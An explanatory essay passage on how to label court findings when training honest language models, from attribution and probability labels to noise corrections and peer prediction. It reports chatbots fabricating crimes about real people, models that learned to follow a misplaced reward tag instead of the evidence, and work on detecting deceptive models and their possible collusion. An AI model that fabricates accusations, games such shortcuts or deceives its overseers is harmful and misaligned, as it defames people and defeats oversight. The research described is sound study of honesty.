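With attribution, the label applies to a statement about the court's finding, such as "a jury convicted Cole of burglary," instead of to "Cole committed the burglary." To be useful, the attributed statement should include the court, the charge, the date, whether the defendant pleaded guilty or went to trial, and the result of any appeal. Attribution also avoids one conflict between labels and a model's beliefs, because a model that thinks Cole is innocent can honestly say that a jury convicted him.

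The builder should also record when someone last checked the case. A dated label such as "The conviction stood in June 2020" remains true even though "Cole is a convicted burglar" stopped being true in 2024. Appeals can take more than a decade, so a single check soon after the trial is not enough. Keeping the case number would let a program look for later rulings before each training run. But editing the dataset doesn't change a model that has already been trained on it, so a model that answers questions about named people should probably look up the current record.

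Wikipedia's policy on living people works partly by attribution. Editors must presume that an accused person is innocent until a court convicts them. If the person is not a public figure, editors must seriously consider leaving out any suggestion of a crime unless there is a conviction. When courts reach results that seem to conflict and neither overrules the other, the article should explain both. The policy's example is O. J. Simpson's two verdicts. The policy is stricter than attribution alone because a sentence like "prosecutors charged Cole with burglary" could be true and still ruin his reputation. It uses a conviction mainly to decide what editors may publish, which is a different question from whether the conviction is correct.

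Always attributing a finding to its source can be evasive. Suppose cameras filmed a man shooting his neighbor, his DNA was on the gun, and he confessed. If a user asks whether he did it, "a court convicted him of murder" is accurate but implies doubt where nobody has any. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) calls deliberately vague answers "epistemic cowardice" if the aim is to avoid controversy or placate people, and treats them as a breach of honesty. It also tells Claude models not to mislead by implication.

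Labels can attribute findings to courts without requiring a model to do so in every answer. The model can learn from court records what courts decided, and use the evidence to reach its own view. If asked about the filmed shooting, it should say that the man did it and mention the film. For a question about Cole in 2020, it should say that a jury convicted him, mainly on one guard's testimony.

This reply is sound, but attributed labels don't teach a model when the evidence is strong enough to say "he did it". If every example about crime begins with "a court found", the model may start all its answers that way. The builder would also need examples of direct answers about well-proved crimes, with truth labels from some other source.

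### Developers' rules on honesty

Anthropic's rules allow attributed answers in some contexts. A model may explain what a tarot card means without discussing whether tarot works, because the user can tell which framework the answer assumes. Similarly, a lawyer who asked in 2020 what was on Cole's criminal record would be asking about legal truth, so "burglary" would be an honest answer even from a model that doubted the verdict. Under the same rules, a model could decline to say whether it thinks Cole is guilty, but it couldn't give a deliberately vague answer to avoid an argument.

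If the model does give an opinion, it should count a court's verdict as part of the evidence. Anthropic's rule about following the evidence even when official bodies disagree doesn't justify ignoring courts.

On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganized its equivalent document, the Model Spec, around five values, including honesty and transparency (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes this value as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. By that standard, a model that knows only the verdict should not speak as if it had examined the evidence.

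How a model should word such an answer is harder to settle, especially when a conviction rests on one eyewitness. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that many of the spec's new examples have answers that are obvious for several reasons at once, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

### Convictions and accusations that chatbots invented

Attributing a finding to its source helps only if the source contains it. In 2023 a journalist, Frederick Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarize a real lawsuit about firearms. ChatGPT replied that the complaint accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of fraud and embezzlement, as Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025) reports. The lawsuit did not involve Walters. ChatGPT had already attributed the false statement to the complaint, so adding "according to the complaint"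 would not have helped.

Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia and lost in May 2025. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, gives the court's three reasons. The court found that a reasonable reader in the position of Riehl, who received the answer from ChatGPT, would not have taken it as fact, because Riehl knew ChatGPT's limits and had seen repeated warnings. It also found that Walters had failed to show that OpenAI was at fault or that he could recover damages. The ruling was still one of the leading decisions on defamation by AI when Tedone reviewed it in July 2026. She doubts that courts will give disclaimers as much weight once people trust chatbots more.

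None of the court's reasons suggests that Walters embezzled anything. But a program that labeled the disputed statement by who won the libel case would mark "Walters embezzled money" as true, because the defendant won.

When Arve Hjalmar Holmen, in Norway, asked ChatGPT who he was, it falsely replied that he had been convicted of murdering two of his sons and trying to kill a third, and sentenced to 21 years in prison (Law Society of Ireland, *ChatGPT faces lawsuit over false murder claim*, 2025). On March 20, 2025, the Austrian privacy group noyb complained on his behalf to Norway's data protection authority (noyb, 2025). The complaint relies on the European Union's rule that personal data must be accurate, so it doesn't depend on whether anyone believed the story.

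The group wants the data protection authority to order OpenAI to delete the false output and fine-tune the model so that it stops producing inaccurate results. Ireland's data protection regulator has since taken the lead on the case. It was still pending in late November 2026, 20 months after the complaint, and the last update noyb lists is from June 2025.

Courts have settled little of the law in this area. Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era* lists other American suits, including *LTL LED v. Google*, which a federal court sent back to a Minnesota state court in January 2026.

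These disputes suggest a good use for attributed labels. Court records can show whether a Norwegian court convicted Holmen of murder, which is a separate question from whether he murdered anyone. A builder could collect real and invented convictions, check each against the records, and train a model to tell them apart or express uncertainty. The labels would be accurate even if some of the real convictions were mistaken.

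### Probability labels

A probability label keeps the statement about the burglary but replaces "true" with a number. The builder might choose 95% for jury convictions that rest on one eyewitness and 99% for those with a DNA match. Let r be the label and q the probability that the model gives. A common training penalty is

−r ln q − (1 − r) ln(1 − q),

which is smallest when q equals r. The model therefore scores best by saying 95%, instead of by claiming to be certain. If 5% of such convictions really are false, its answers will be well calibrated across the whole group.

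Labelling a guilty verdict "95%" instead of "true" discourages overconfidence, but in an individual case it only slightly reduces the penalty on a model that has good reason to give a low chance of guilt. Suppose the model takes account of the DNA from the window and gives Cole a 5% chance of guilt. With the label "true", its penalty is 2.94 higher than if it had given 95%. With the label "95%", the difference is 2.65.

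Another difficulty is that most kinds of finding have no estimated error rate. A builder who guesses that 95% of guilty pleas to shoplifting are correct teaches the model to sound calibrated about a figure nobody has measured. Even a correct figure is an average over all cases of that kind, so a model could match it by recognizing the kind of case and ignoring the evidence.

### Correcting for known error rates

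A statistical correction leaves the labels alone and changes how training interprets them. It uses a noise transition matrix, a table of how often each true answer produces each label. Spencer's estimates for American juries give this one:

| | Jury convicts (label "true") | Jury acquits (label "false") |
|---|---|---|
| Defendant did it | 86% | 14% |
| Defendant did not do it | 25% | 75% |

If the probability that a defendant did it is p, the chance of a "true" label is

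0.86p + 0.25(1 − p).

Suppose juries convict 69% of the defendants in some group. Solving for p, the share who committed the crime, gives (0.69 − 0.25) / 0.61, or about 72%. In training, the model estimates p for each case, the formula 0.25 + 0.61p converts that estimate into a predicted chance of conviction, and the developer compares the prediction with the actual label. The model can then fit the labels even if its estimates of who committed the crime differ from some of the verdicts.

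This approach penalizes justified dissent much less. A model that gives Cole a 5% chance of guilt predicts a 28% chance of conviction, because juries convict a fair number of innocent people, while one that gives him a 95% chance of guilt predicts an 83% chance of conviction. The first model's penalty is 1.08 higher than the second's, compared with 2.65 higher under the probability label.

The correction depends on the error rates being right. Suppose juries convict half of the defendants in another group. If they convict 25% of innocent defendants, the formula implies that 41% of the group did it. If they convict 10% of innocent defendants, the answer is 53%, and if they convict 50%, it is zero. The verdicts would be the same in all three situations, so the builder can't use them to tell which answer is correct.

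Correcting for average error rates can fail, even if the averages are accurate, when the rates vary from case to case. Suppose juries convict 45% of innocent defendants when a police officer testifies against them and 5% when no officer does. If the two kinds of case are equally common among innocent defendants, the average is 25%, as in the matrix. Suppose also that half of the defendants in each group are guilty. Juries will convict 65.5% of the first group and 45.5% of the second. Applying the average matrix to both would produce estimates that 66% of the first group and 34% of the second were guilty. The model would then learn a difference in guilt between the groups that comes entirely from jurors' trust in the police.

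Chew and colleagues note that correction methods often assume a fixed error rate for each true answer, or treat errors as random, because the causes of labeling mistakes are poorly understood. They also describe methods that estimate each labeler's reliability by comparing several labelers' answers to the same items, and some that allow for certain items being harder to label. These methods are more promising in principle, but most criminal cases have only one verdict, so there is nothing to compare it with. A builder would need a set of retested cases for each kind of finding, and could use those cases directly as labels.

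### Keeping only findings with physical evidence

The strictest approach is to keep a finding only if physical evidence supports it and that evidence doesn't rely on the witness, the verdict or the system in dispute. The Houston laboratory's drug tests would qualify, but printouts from the Post Office's Horizon software would not, even though they looked like objective records. This approach should also list the methods it accepts, such as DNA and chemical tests, because misleading forensic evidence contributed to many false convictions.

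The filter would have correctly excluded Cole's case in 2020. After 2024, it would support the label "the blood on the window came from the other man". The blood alone would not prove that he meant to steal anything, since physical evidence rarely shows what someone intended. For the same reason, the filter would remove most findings of fraud, which depend on what people knew.

Even if a filter removed every wrong finding, training on the rest could teach a model to agree with courts, because the word "convicted" would always predict the right answer. Jia and Wu (2026) tested this kind of clue in *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*. They fine-tuned three language models on correctly labelled multiple-choice questions, with the tag "(Reward: 5)" beside the correct option and "(Reward: 0)" beside the others. When they moved the "(Reward: 5)" tag to a wrong option, the models chose that option on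 97% to 100% of questions.

An ordinary test would not have revealed this, because the models still answered 72% to 78% of the questions correctly on average without the tags. The word in the tag hardly mattered, since the nonsense word "Florp" had the same effect. Telling two of the models to ignore the tag did not help.

A model trained on filtered verdicts might depend on the word "convicted" in the same way and then accept a false conviction. Attributed data carries the same risk if a field such as "conviction upheld" appears only beside claims that are true. These experiments used tags that pointed directly to an answer, so a word in a long court report may have a weaker effect.

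Jia and Wu's results suggest that making the clue less reliable would help. In one experiment, a model followed a misleading tag on 95% of questions if the tag had always been right in training, but on only 5% if it had been right half the time. Builders could therefore add cases like Cole's, where the text includes the conviction but the label is the correct answer, "he didn't do it". But the model's reliance on the tag rose steeply as the tag became more reliable, so a few exonerations among thousands of correct convictions may not be enough.

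### Training without official labels

Developers can teach honesty without using examples of crimes by training on statements they can check directly, such as claims that a program passes its tests or that a model took a particular action. If a test failed and the model tells the user that it passed, developers can use the test log to label the statement false without a court finding.

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) used this principle to build the dataset of 163,016 transcripts in *Telling FIBS*. They label each example by whether the model contradicts a fact already established in the transcript. The dataset is used to train probes, small classifiers that check a language model's internal activity for signs that it is saying something it believes is false. Many examples take an existing conversation, such as one from the *MASK* benchmark, and add a question like "Did you answer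 accurately?" The researchers know whether the first answer was honest, so they also know whether "yes" is a lie.

Hollinsworth and colleagues estimate that 0.74% of their labels are wrong (95% interval 0.57% to 0.99%), or about 1,200 transcripts. They compared the labels with the judgments of another language model, Claude Fable 5, so the figure is the rate at which the labels and that model disagree. The much higher estimate that 4.1% of American death sentences are false convictions measures something different.

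A model judge can be wrong about a label, just as a judge and jury can agree on a wrong verdict. If Claude Fable 5 misreads a transcript, it may count a correct label as an error. If it makes the same mistake as the models the researchers used to filter the labels, the error stays hidden. The narrow interval covers only sampling uncertainty, so it doesn't rule out either problem. A model judge is still more useful here than for verdicts, because the transcript contains the fact that settles the question, whereas a transcript of Cole's trial would not contain the DNA result.

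Peer prediction goes further and uses no truth labels at all. Economists developed it to get honest answers from people when nobody can check them. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted it to language models. Several models answer the same question, and a separate model, called the expert, estimates how likely one model's answer is before and after reading another's. The model whose answer the expert reads gets the score

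ln P(other answer, given this answer) − ln P(other answer).

If reading the first model's answer raises the expert's estimate from 40% to 80%, the first model scores ln 2, or about 0.69. If the answer misleads the expert and lowers the estimate to 20%, the model scores −0.69. The idea is that an honest, informative answer gives information about the same world the other models are describing. A well-informed model can even help predict a worse one's mistakes, as a good student can guess where classmates will go wrong.

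Qiu and colleagues tested this on 37,079 questions from 85 subjects, including mathematics, medicine and law. They fine-tuned a model with 8 billion parameters on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. Training it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores then recovered most of the lost accuracy, although the expert had only 135 million parameters. This also worked better than asking a model with 7 billion parameters to judge the answers directly.

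Peer prediction also detected deceptive models more than 100 times the size of the expert, while ordinary model judges did worse than random guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times their size. This matters because developers may soon need to check models more capable than any judge they trust.

Qiu and colleagues also prove that if all the models start from the same expectations, honest answers are an equilibrium, meaning no model can expect to gain by lying while the others are honest. A second proof shows that this holds approximately for models with different expectations, if there are enough of them and they are varied. Neither proof covers models that collude, which the paper leaves as an open problem.

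Peer prediction can also reward a shared mistake in cases like Cole's. The experiments used questions whose answers a program can check, so the researchers could confirm that higher scores went with true answers. Before 2024, however, most models' information about Cole would have come from reports of his conviction. Their honest answers could all state that he burgled the warehouse, and they would score well because each answer would help to predict the others.
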